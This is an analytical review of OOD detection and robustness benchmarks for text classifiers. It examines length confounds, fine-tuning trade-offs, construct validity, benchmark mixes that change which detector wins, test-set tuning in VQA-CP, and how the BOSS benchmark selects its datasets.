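The averages alone don't determine its AUROC, because that also depends on how much lengths vary. Suppose that the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution in each dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of texts are then between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median length. The detector ranks a pair of texts correctly if the OOD text's log length is further from the ID average than the ID text's is. This happens exactly when the sum and the difference of the two deviations have the same sign, which gives

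$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(d)^2+\big(1-\Phi(d)\big)^2,\qquad d=\frac{\left|\ln(L_{\text{OOD}}/L_{\text{ID}})\right|}{0.8\sqrt{2}}$$

Here *L* is average length and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *d*. For SST-2 and IMDB, the length ratio is 12.1, so *d* is 2.20, Φ(*d*) is 0.986 and the AUROC is about 97%. The table shows the same calculation for all eight pairs from Chen and colleagues, next to the AUROCs they measured with Mahalanobis distance.

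| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Average lengths | Length rule (estimate) | Untouched RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 19 and 230 | 97% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 230 and 19 | 97% | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| Background | Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 17 and 68 | 80% | 90.6% | 65.8% |
| Background | Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 68 and 17 | 80% | 83.8% | 62.4% |
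| Semantic | News Category | Withheld classes | 30 and 29 | 50% | 57.5% | 83.4% |
| Semantic | AG News | Withheld classes | 23 and 21 | 50% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| Semantic | ROSTD | Unknown requests | 7 and 7 | 50% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Semantic | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 8 and 9 | 50% | 82.7% | 97.6% |

(The paper prints 3.41 for the fine-tuned model on News Category, but its reported average implies about 83.4.)

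All four background pairs differ sharply in length and none of the semantic pairs do, so comparing the two types of shift also means comparing pairs that a word count can separate with pairs that it can't. On the background pairs, the length rule would come fairly close to RoBERTa without fine-tuning and would beat fine-tuned RoBERTa on all four. These estimates would change with a different spread of lengths, but no plausible spread would make the rule much better on the semantic pairs.

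A real baseline of this kind would take almost no compute to run. If it scored 97% on a benchmark, a more sophisticated detector could improve on it by at most three points. A detector that scored lower than the baseline would be missing a difference that counting words reveals. But the baseline could not prove that a successful detector uses length, because the detector might rely on vocabulary, which was enough for the bag-of-words oracle to separate most same-task pairs almost perfectly. Length also can't explain why untouched RoBERTa reached 95.2% on ROSTD, where the two groups have the same average length.

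Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include a length rule among the methods they compare. The closest test, on different data, is in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), which computed several OOD scores from the internal states of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The ID and OOD texts came from the same collection, such as ordinary text messages and spam. Saghir sorted the texts into bins by length and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin, so that length could no longer separate the groups well.

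After texts were matched by length, one score's AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam and from 83.6% to 45.5% on prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Most of its apparent success had come from length, or from very long and very short texts that the matching removed. Another score fell only from 89.0% to 82.8% on spam. A third rose from 52.8% to 80.5%, so differences in length can also hide a useful signal. Matching discards texts whose lengths occur in only one group. It left only 30% of the spam dataset in one of Saghir's analyses, and it might leave very little of SST-2 and IMDB.

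Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem. In *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), researchers trained detectors on human texts and on ChatGPT texts whose prompts did not specify a length. The two groups therefore differed in length, and the detectors tended to classify short texts as human. The researchers call length an "irrelevant feature" because ChatGPT can write short texts too, and they recommend collecting training texts of similar length.

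Saghir also shows that matching lengths isn't enough to make a distance score work. On length-matched hate speech texts, a classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 64.4%, while a distance score based on the same features had 44.4%. The hateful texts were centred further from the ID average, but they were also more alike. For example, suppose the ID embeddings are −2 and 2 and the OOD embeddings are 0.9 and 1.1. The ID average is 0 and the OOD average is 1, but both OOD points are closer to 0 than either ID point is. A distance score therefore depends on how varied each dataset is as well as where its embeddings are centred, and datasets for different tasks can differ in both.

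### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning hurts detection of background shift because the model loses general information about language, including length. They tested this with probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of a text from its embedding. If the classifier succeeds, the embedding contains information about that property.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and saved copies of the model during training. For each copy, they trained one probe to predict sentence length and another to recognise sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped, using 100,000 examples per probe. As fine-tuning continued, sentiment accuracy generally rose, while both probes became less accurate. The AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also gradually fell.

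This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once, and several could decline together without one causing another. A more direct test would cut IMDB reviews to about 19 tokens and measure how much of the untouched model's advantage remained.

They tried to preserve the original features during fine-tuning. The most successful of three methods trained the classification layer first and then the rest of the network. Under background shift, it lowered the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepted from 81.0% to 60.3%, still far above the 29.9% for the model without fine-tuning. Under semantic shift, it raised the share from 33.9% to 41.6%. This is better evidence than the probes because it involves an intervention.

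Their own solution, GNOME, keeps both models and averages their distances:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here *d*<sub>pre</sub> and *d*<sub>ft</sub> are the Mahalanobis distances in the untouched and fine-tuned models, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over held-out ID texts. The two models produce distances of different sizes, so without this scaling the larger one would dominate the score. If a text's distance is six standard deviations above the mean in the untouched model and equal to the mean in the fine-tuned one, its score is −3, and a detector would probably flag it.

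The table shows the share of OOD texts that each method accepted when 95% of ID texts passed.

| Method | Background pairs | Semantic pairs | Cross-task, SST-2 as ID | Cross-task, 20 Newsgroups as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched RoBERTa | 29.9% | 70.7% | 35.8% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.0% | 33.9% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 26.0% | 0.01% |

On each type of shift, GNOME does slightly worse than the better single model and much better than the worse one, but it still accepts over a third of OOD texts as in-distribution.

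On 20 Newsgroups, adding the fine-tuned model made no difference. Chen and colleagues take the success of the model without fine-tuning there as a sign that background shift dominates those pairs. Inferring the type of shift from the detector that works best is a little circular, but the large differences in length also suggest background shift. Uppaal and colleagues list very similar pairs as semantic shifts. The labels do change in those pairs, but the detector apparently doesn't need that change to separate the datasets.

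Surface cues can matter even when ID and OOD texts have a similar form. Ouyang and colleagues built a likelihood-based detector by training a set of vectors that, when placed before a text, make GPT-2 more likely to generate ID sentences. The detector scores a text by how much these vectors raise its probability. On CLINC150, the OOD requests that the detector missed often began with the same two tokens as ID requests. An assistant that can answer "what is my account balance" might therefore accept "what is my blood type" partly because of how it begins.

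### Large language models on easy and hard pairs

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of comparison with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million in RoBERTa's usual version. For "far" pairs, they used SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID and datasets for other tasks as OOD. For "near" pairs, they took the banking or travel requests in CLINC150 and withheld half of the intents as OOD. The table shows AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, computed on the embedding of each text's last token.

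| Model | Far, SST-2 | Far, 20 Newsgroups | Near, banking | Near, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untouched | 99.1% | 99.7% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| 13B, untouched | 99.2% | 99.6% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 30B, untouched | 99.4% | 99.5% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| 65B, untouched | 99.1% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

Every model size scores close to 100% on the far pairs, so those scores can't be used to tell the smallest model from the largest. Scores on the near pairs do improve with size, although for banking most of the improvement comes between 30 and 65 billion parameters.

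Fine-tuning narrows the gap further, but the remaining gap is larger than it appears from AUROC. At a threshold that passed 95% of ID texts, the fine-tuned 7B model accepted 0.4% and 0.3% of OOD texts on the far pairs, compared with 4.5% on travel and 23.1% on banking. Some of the errors involve requests that a person might also confuse. LLaMA classified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance, when the correct intent was the balance of a bill.

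Fine-tuning damaged RoBERTa's performance on the far pairs but not LLaMA's. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the training method. They trained LLaMA to write out the name of the class, and detection was consistently worse when they attached an ordinary classifier instead. The trade-off that Chen and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how researchers usually fine-tune smaller models.

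In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) prompted GPT-4o with a list of known intents and a "fallback" option for anything else. They left half of each dataset's intents off the list. Without examples, GPT-4o recognised 82.9% of the unknown requests in CLINC150 but only 66.0% in BANKING77, a set of 77 banking intents. Sali and Toraman attribute the lower score to noisy labels in BANKING77. Another likely reason is that CLINC150 covers several domains, so a missing intent is often less similar to the known ones.

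With up to 45 examples of each known intent, GPT-4o became better at sorting familiar banking requests but recognised only 53.9% of the unknown ones. The best results came when a small classifier proposed an intent and GPT-4o confirmed or rejected it. With a prompt that emphasised unknown requests, this combination recognised 84.0% of them in BANKING77 and 99.4% in CLINC150. However, it was worse at sorting familiar requests with this prompt than with a more neutral one.

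The number of known intents also affects detection. In another experiment on CLINC150, Sali and Toraman kept the unknown (OOD) requests the same and raised the number of known intents from 37 to 112. With examples in the prompt, the share of unknown requests that GPT-4o recognised fell from 91.0% to 78.1%. A longer list contains more intents that an unknown request could resemble.

The study has no cross-task pairs, so it can't show how large the gap between easy and hard pairs is for GPT-4o. It does show that unseen intents within a domain were still difficult for a model far more capable than RoBERTa. But models have improved quickly. On BANKING77 without examples, GPT-4o's F1 score for unknown requests was 71.6%. This score combines the share of unknown requests it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct. An earlier study, with somewhat different prompts and splits, reported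 33.8% for GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the gap between easy and hard pairs may well be smaller today.

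## How does an undefined target weaken a benchmark's validity?

Readers of OOD benchmark scores have to decide what the scores are evidence of. Psychologists met the same problem with tests of personality, which cannot be measured directly, and named the quality a good test needs "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. The study had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for large language models. The papers defined what they measured in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition, so OOD detection is not unusual in lacking one.

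Their framework suggests three questions about a set of dataset pairs. Does the score measure OOD detection, so that detectors that do well on one test of it also do well on another? Do the pairs cover the cases that matter, or only those that were easy to obtain? Do the results predict how a detector will behave in use?

### Do different tests agree?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. Many benchmarks are said to measure it, and if they all do, models' scores on them should converge to some extent. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity.

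Chen and colleagues reported enough results to try this on OOD detection. They tested eleven existing detectors on four background pairs and four semantic pairs. One can rank the detectors by average AUROC on each type and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a detector's two ranks and *n* is 11. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Here the squared differences add up to 209.5, so ρ is about 0.05. Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa without fine-tuning comes first under background shift and tenth under semantic shift. Several of the eleven detectors are close relatives, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but a detector's rank on one type of shift says almost nothing about its rank on the other.

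Both tests can still be good, because the two types of pair may measure different abilities, as tests of spelling and arithmetic do. The problem arises when researchers call both results "OOD detection" and average them.

### How the mix of pairs picks the winner

Let *w* be the share of background pairs in a benchmark. Using the averages that Chen and colleagues found with Mahalanobis distance, the expected overall AUROCs are

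$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{untouched}}(w)&=93.29\,w+74.22\,(1-w)\\
A_{\text{fine-tuned}}(w)&=72.25\,w+88.54\,(1-w)
\end{aligned}$$

The two are equal when *w* = 14.32/35.36, or about 40.5%. The model without fine-tuning does better than the fine-tuned model above that share and worse below it.

| Background pairs : semantic pairs | Untouched RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 4 | **83.8%** | 80.4% |
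| 3 : 5 | 81.4% | **82.4%** |
| 2 : 6 | 79.0% | **84.5%** |

The 4 : 4 row is the mix Chen and colleagues used. In the other rows, each new pair is assumed to score the average of the existing pairs of its type. Under that assumption, replacing one of the four background pairs with a semantic pair would change the winner.

With all eleven detectors in the comparison, four different ones can come first.

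| Background pairs out of eight | Detector with the highest average |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned model |
| 2 to 4 | Mahalanobis, model fine-tuned with an extra contrastive objective from Zhou and colleagues |
| 5 to 7 | Nearest neighbour, untouched model |
| 8 | Mahalanobis, untouched model |

The detector that scores highest on the 4:4 mix, with 86.5%, is not the best on either type of shift alone. It may still be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect.

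An average AUROC can be meaningful. If the ID data and the detector stay the same, the AUROC against a mixture of OOD sources is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each source's share. The weights describe how often each kind of unfamiliar text appears. Justifying them requires knowing what users send, but a benchmark designer who picks four pairs of each type is usually aiming for balance, not estimating frequency. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by reporting the two averages separately.

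### Convenient pairs and important ones

Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took their test items only from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. They call this convenience sampling and illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Cross-task pairs have the same weakness because they inherit their differences in length from the datasets.

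The choice of convenient tests can affect what a whole field believes about its methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled OOD data, using 29 datasets, 27 of them image collections. Most of the methods worked well on images with artificial corruptions, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location. Earlier papers had mostly tested on artificial corruptions.

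An OOD dataset can also contain many examples of familiar classes. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a collection of scenes used as OOD data, overlaps in meaning with ImageNet, the ID data. Suppose this means that 60% of the "OOD" images show a familiar class. A perfect detector of new classes would rank the other 40% as stranger than every ID image but could only guess on the familiar 60%, so its AUROC would be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. A detector that recognised the style of the Places photographs could score higher.

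### Eight detectors by degree and kind of shift

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, first across degrees of distribution shift and then across kinds of shift.

To vary the degree of shift, Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on HuffPost headlines from seven subjects and sorted the OOD texts by intuition. They counted headlines on other subjects and tweets as near, reviews of films and businesses as far, and texts in nine other languages as distinct. The nearest-neighbour detector's results roughly followed this order, with AUROCs of 80.1% on the other headlines, 92.9% on tweets, between 96.4% and 99.8% on reviews, and 99.6% on other languages. The results for ViM, which combines a text's embedding with the classifier's raw outputs, did not follow it. ViM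 beat MSP on both near datasets but lost to it on two of the three far ones, IMDB and Yelp. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts after training on short ones. The headlines average ten words and the IMDB reviews 231.

To compare kinds of shift, they used six semantic pairs from the computer, politics and sports groups of 20 Newsgroups, and six background pairs from IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. The table shows average AUROCs calculated from their results, alongside the result for headlines on withheld subjects.

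| Detector | What it uses | Withheld headlines | Semantic pairs | Background pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probability of the top class | 74.2% | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| Energy | Raw outputs before the softmax | 77.6% | 95.7% | 81.3% |
| ReAct | Outputs after capping large activations | 77.5% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradients in the last layer | 77.2% | 95.2% | 72.2% |
| KL-Matching | Difference from each class's typical output | 62.9% | 78.2% | 49.7% |
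| DICE | Outputs from a subset of the weights | 58.2% | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | Embedding | 80.1% | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| ViM | Embedding and raw outputs | 79.9% | 98.1% | 91.2% |

Energy and GradNorm both beat MSP on all six semantic pairs and lost to it on all six background pairs. For GradNorm the losses ranged from 5.5 to 14.4 points. For Energy they were between 0.1 and 1.1 points, smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so one shouldn't make much of them. (Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests at all.)

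Baran and colleagues conclude that background shift was particularly hard to detect. It was harder than the semantic shift in the newsgroup pairs, but those pairs combine very different subjects, such as politics and computers. The withheld headlines are also a semantic shift, and every detector except KL-Matching and DICE scored at least 16 points lower on them than its average on the newsgroup pairs. MSP and the nearest-neighbour detector did worse on the headlines than on any of the six background pairs. If the headlines had been the only semantic test, the study could have concluded that semantic shift was harder to detect.

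Baran and colleagues also built fake headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. The best detector reached only 67.6% on fakes made from familiar subjects. They count this as a failure because a person would recognise the texts as OOD. They also take it as a sign that the model treats text much like an unordered bag of words. This is reasonable if OOD means "unlike anything the source would publish". But a jumble of words from political headlines may still be recognisably about politics, and a developer who only wants to catch new subjects might be happy for the classifier to accept it.

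### The same complaint about images

Researchers in computer vision had already raised these objections and had an easy way to demonstrate them. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and fitted a simple statistical model to the colour values of individual pixels. This model does not represent shapes or objects. They used it to detect five OOD datasets from a standard benchmark and measured average precision, which is high when the images a detector ranks as most unusual are OOD.

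The model scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five datasets, which compared well with methods from recent papers. It scored 58.1% on the fifth. When Ahmed and Courville withheld one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested whether the model could detect it, average precision was 11.2%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because average precision depends on how many OOD images a test contains, but guessing would give about 10%. MSP averaged 34.9% on the same task.

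Ahmed and Courville's explanation is that the benchmarks never state a context. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should recognise the bed. They argue that a detector should respond to changes in whatever the task is about, and that the system should be robust to all other changes. That would rule out background shift as a target, which many NLP researchers would not accept. Their weaker claim, that one can't tell which changes matter without knowing the task, is hard to dispute.

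Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, asked whether any popular method was reliably better than the others. They ran MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 16 image pairs with the same training procedure. Mahalanobis distance outperformed ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when they used a tenth of the training data. They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance, which takes many examples to estimate.

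Two artificial two-dimensional datasets show that such reversals don't depend on the details of neural networks. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the training points and from the line that separates the two classes. A classifier is extremely confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score has 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the line, next to a few stray training points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance score has 32.5%. The classifiers label every ID test point correctly in both datasets, so accuracy doesn't reveal these failures. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the OOD detection problem is too broad and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods behave consistently.

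The result with less training data may be the most worrying for someone who wants to use a detector, because the ranking did not hold with fewer examples even though the datasets were the same. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors of machine-written text also get worse when trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Training on several benchmarks at once still left them far below their ID performance. A score that doesn't predict how a detector will do on another benchmark is unlikely to predict how it will do in use.

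### When researchers tune for the test

A benchmark can lose validity after publication even if nobody changes it. Bean and colleagues warn that when many people try to improve results on a popular benchmark, they select methods that suit it in particular. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found an extreme case in VQA-CP, a test of OOD generalisation in which a model answers questions about pictures.

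VQA-CP is meant to penalise models that guess from the question without looking at the picture. Its data is split so that answers common for a type of question in training are rare in testing, and vice versa. The answer frequencies in training and testing turned out to be roughly inverse. Suppose that 90% of training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", and 90% of such test questions have the answer "no". A program that ignores the picture and the rest of the question, and randomly answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of those test questions.

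Teney and colleagues built such a program, which drew its answers at random with the training frequencies inverted. It got 83.3% of yes/no questions right, compared with 72.8% for the best published method they listed. On questions about numbers it got 49.3%, compared with 31.1%. It got almost all the remaining test questions wrong. On questions from the training distribution, its accuracy fell to 55.4% for yes/no questions and 11.1% for questions about numbers.

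Most published methods for VQA-CP relied on how its split was constructed, some inadvertently. The dataset also had no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of an OOD test, which should simulate a situation where the developer doesn't know the test distribution.

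This doesn't prove that anyone has tuned text detectors in the same way, but researchers have had the opportunity. Ouyang and colleagues used reviews from their OOD dataset to help choose when to stop training, and researchers have used Multi30K and WMT16 as OOD data since 2018. A definition would make tuning easier to notice, though it wouldn't prevent it. Researchers could build new pairs that meet the definition and check whether the scores hold up. They can't do this with an arbitrary list of pairs, because it doesn't specify what a new pair would have to look like.

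### Detectors built for another question

Li and colleagues think better pairs would not solve the problem, because the usual scores measure label uncertainty or feature distance, not whether an input comes from a different distribution. In one demonstration, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and it gave the two animals similar features.

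They also argue that the popular remedies do not fix the mismatch. Adding an "other" class helped only when the OOD examples in training resembled those in testing. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most image datasets with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in a new style. A benchmark that measures only detection would not show this loss of accuracy.

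Li and colleagues share Zhang and Wischik's objection to scoring inputs by ID density alone. They give an example in which ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores values by their true ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%. If the detector instead uses a wrong model whose mean is far below zero, it always rates the lower of two values as more familiar, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. The wrong model does better because the OOD values in this example tend to be higher than the ID values.

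Their evidence from text is less convincing. They used BART, a language model, trained on MNLI, with SNLI and QNLI as OOD data. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not contain the answer. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, MSP also accepted 82.6% of QNLI pairs and 95.6% of SNLI pairs, the latter no better than chance. But in tests by Arora, Huang and He, a classifier trained on MNLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI, so a developer who wants the model to generalise would want MSP to accept the SNLI pairs.

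The argument also runs into the problem of definition, because Li and colleagues accept that what counts as OOD is "ultimately user-defined". They imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat. That doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species, who should model only "dog" and "cat". Asking whether an input comes from a different distribution is therefore also incomplete until someone says which differences count.

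### What imperfect pairs can still show

Defenders of existing benchmarks can reply that no single dataset pair has to be valid on its own. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures of a concept can be useful when none is adequate alone, and Ahmed and Courville allow that tests between datasets may have some value as a preliminary check. Ahmed and Courville's pixel model is an example of why several tests help, since it passed four and its weakness showed only on the fifth dataset and the withheld classes.

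This works only if the pairs have different flaws. If five pairs all differ in length, a detector that only counts words could pass all five. It also works better for finding weak detectors than for ranking strong ones, because the ranking usually depends on the mix of pairs. But if one detector beats another on every pair, no choice of weights can reverse their order. In the tests by Baran and colleagues, KL-Matching and DICE scored below MSP on all 20 combinations of ID and OOD data, and the nearest-neighbour detector scored above MSP on all 20. They used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, mostly for images, so better settings might make the two weak methods competitive.

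Even if one detector beats another in every comparison, calling it better requires agreement about which texts a detector should reject. KL-Matching and DICE look weak on almost any definition of OOD, because they did worse than MSP even on new subjects. Whether the nearest-neighbour detector is better than MSP depends partly on the definition. It was much better at flagging Yelp reviews for a classifier trained on IMDB, with an AUROC of 97.5% against 76.0%, but Lang and colleagues would consider flagging those reviews a mistake because they count only new classes as OOD.

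## Can the size and kind of a shift be measured?

Cross-task pairs make detection too easy because the two datasets differ in so many ways. In tests of OOD generalisation, the datasets tend to differ too little. The OOD texts need labels for the task, so researchers usually take a second dataset built for it, which may be so similar to the training data, or so easy, that accuracy barely changes. Several groups have therefore tried to measure the size of a shift before calling a dataset OOD.

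### Popular datasets as OOD tests

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. It keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 13 OOD test sets with matching labels, mostly from popular datasets in other domains. For example, a model trained on SST-2 is tested on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the online shop Flipkart.

The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on GLUE and 74.6 on the OOD sets. People who had seen instructions and a few ID examples averaged 87.1 and 81.3. But scores varied widely between tasks. On OOD sentiment, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% and people scored 92.4%, which leaves little room for improvement. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 37.9 and people scored 59.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the correct answers. Both tasks count equally towards the average,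 although the sentiment shift seems to barely affect the model's performance.

### How BOSS chooses its datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity and without a coherent procedure. They think that the shifts in earlier work were generally not challenging enough to show how robust a model is. Their evidence includes a measure of similarity between datasets. They turn each text into an embedding with SimCSE, a model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and average the embeddings over each dataset. If μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the two averages, the similarity is

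$$\text{Sim}(A,B)=100\times\frac{\mu_A\cdot\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert}$$

A dataset has a similarity of 100 to itself, and very different datasets can score around zero or slightly below. SST and IMDb, one of the standard pairs, score 84.6.

Yuan and colleagues built their own benchmark, BOSS, with three rules:

1. The ID dataset should be large and diverse.
2. The OOD datasets should come from different sources and have low similarity to the ID dataset.
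3. Among the remaining candidates, the benchmark should use those that cause the largest drops in performance.

Yuan and colleagues' choice of toxicity datasets shows how the rules work. They used Civil Comments as the ID dataset because it was by far the largest and covered six subtypes of toxicity, and they removed two candidates for being too similar to it. Two others consisted of tweets, so they kept only Implicit Hate, whose toxic messages are harder to recognise. They dropped a dataset called Hate Speech because a model trained on Civil Comments classified 80.4% of it correctly. That left Implicit Hate, ToxiGen and AdvCivil, a dataset they had created by making adversarial changes to Civil Comments.

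The full benchmark has five tasks and 20 datasets. The scores below are for models fine-tuned on the ID dataset. They are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 scores for the last two.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (90.9) | DynaSent (47.4), SemEval (49.9), SST (75.2) |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (87.2) | AdvCivil (57.5), Implicit Hate (63.8), ToxiGen (68.8) |
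| Entailment | MNLI (89.4) | ANLI (36.2), ContractNLI (37.1), WANLI (63.3) |
| Finding names of people, places etc. | Few-NERD (79.9) | CoNLL (69.1), E-NER (48.0), WNUT (45.5) |
| Finding answers in a passage | SQuAD (93.1) | AdvQA (51.2), NewsQA (63.8), SearchQA (37.5) |

BOSS is a hard benchmark. Yuan and colleagues tried five methods meant to make models more robust, and none clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning across it.

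### Similar datasets are not always easier

The second and third rules can conflict. The model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than on Amazon itself, but only 47.4% on DynaSent. Yet Amazon is less similar to IMDb (36.7) than to DynaSent (57.3) by the benchmark's own measure. The rank correlation between similarity and performance, calculated from the published tables, is weak or negative for most tasks.

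| Task | Candidate OOD datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6 | 0.37 |
| Toxicity | 7 | −0.32 |
| Entailment | 7 | 0.04 |
| Finding names | 4 | 0.60 |
| Finding answers | 7 | −0.29 |

If models did better on datasets similar to their training data, all five correlations should be clearly positive. Each uses only four to seven datasets, so none is reliable on its own. The two negative correlations are largely due to AdvCivil and AdvQA, which were built from the ID data to make models fail. Without them, the correlations are 0.09 for toxicity and −0.09 for question answering, both close to zero.

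In three of the five tasks, Yuan and colleagues kept the candidate most similar to the ID data and dropped the least similar one.

| Task | Most similar candidate, kept | Similarity | Score | Least similar candidate, dropped | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | 95.2 | 57.5 | HSOL | 51.0 | 76.0 |
| Entailment | WANLI | 85.2 | 63.3 | BioNLI | 2.3 | 77.6 |
| Finding answers | AdvQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | SQuAD Shifts | 42.8 | 89.0 |

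They kept three datasets and exempted them from the similarity rule because each derives from the ID dataset and could be expected to resemble it. That explains the resemblance, but it isn't a reason to regard the datasets as distinct. A better defence of AdvQA is that its writers changed the questions, while the measure compares only the passages. The measure also leaves out the hypotheses in entailment data, so in both tasks it can miss the part of an example that has changed.

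BioNLI is perhaps the oddest omission from the benchmark. Its text is biomedical, its premises are about eleven times as long as MNLI's, and its similarity to MNLI is close to zero, so most people would call it OOD for a model trained on MNLI. Yuan and colleagues left it out because the model did fairly well on it. The benchmark therefore omits a case where generalisation apparently succeeded.

The difficulty of BOSS's splits comes from the third rule, since low similarity did not reliably make a dataset hard. Later descriptions can obscure this. For example, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) says that BOSS uses its similarity measure to construct the most challenging splits.

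### Out-of-distribution or just difficult?

Choosing datasets by accuracy loss is useful because a benchmark that models already pass can't show whether a new method helps, and because users care more about errors than about distances between embeddings. But if researchers keep only datasets on which a model does badly, their selection partly guarantees the poor results, which are then little evidence about OOD data in general.

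*Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) treats lower accuracy as a fairly reliable sign that data are OOD, although OOD accuracy was higher in three cases in its own BERT experiments. IMDb would be another exception for the Amazon model. If lower accuracy were the test, unusually hard Amazon reviews could count as OOD while IMDb's movie reviews would not.

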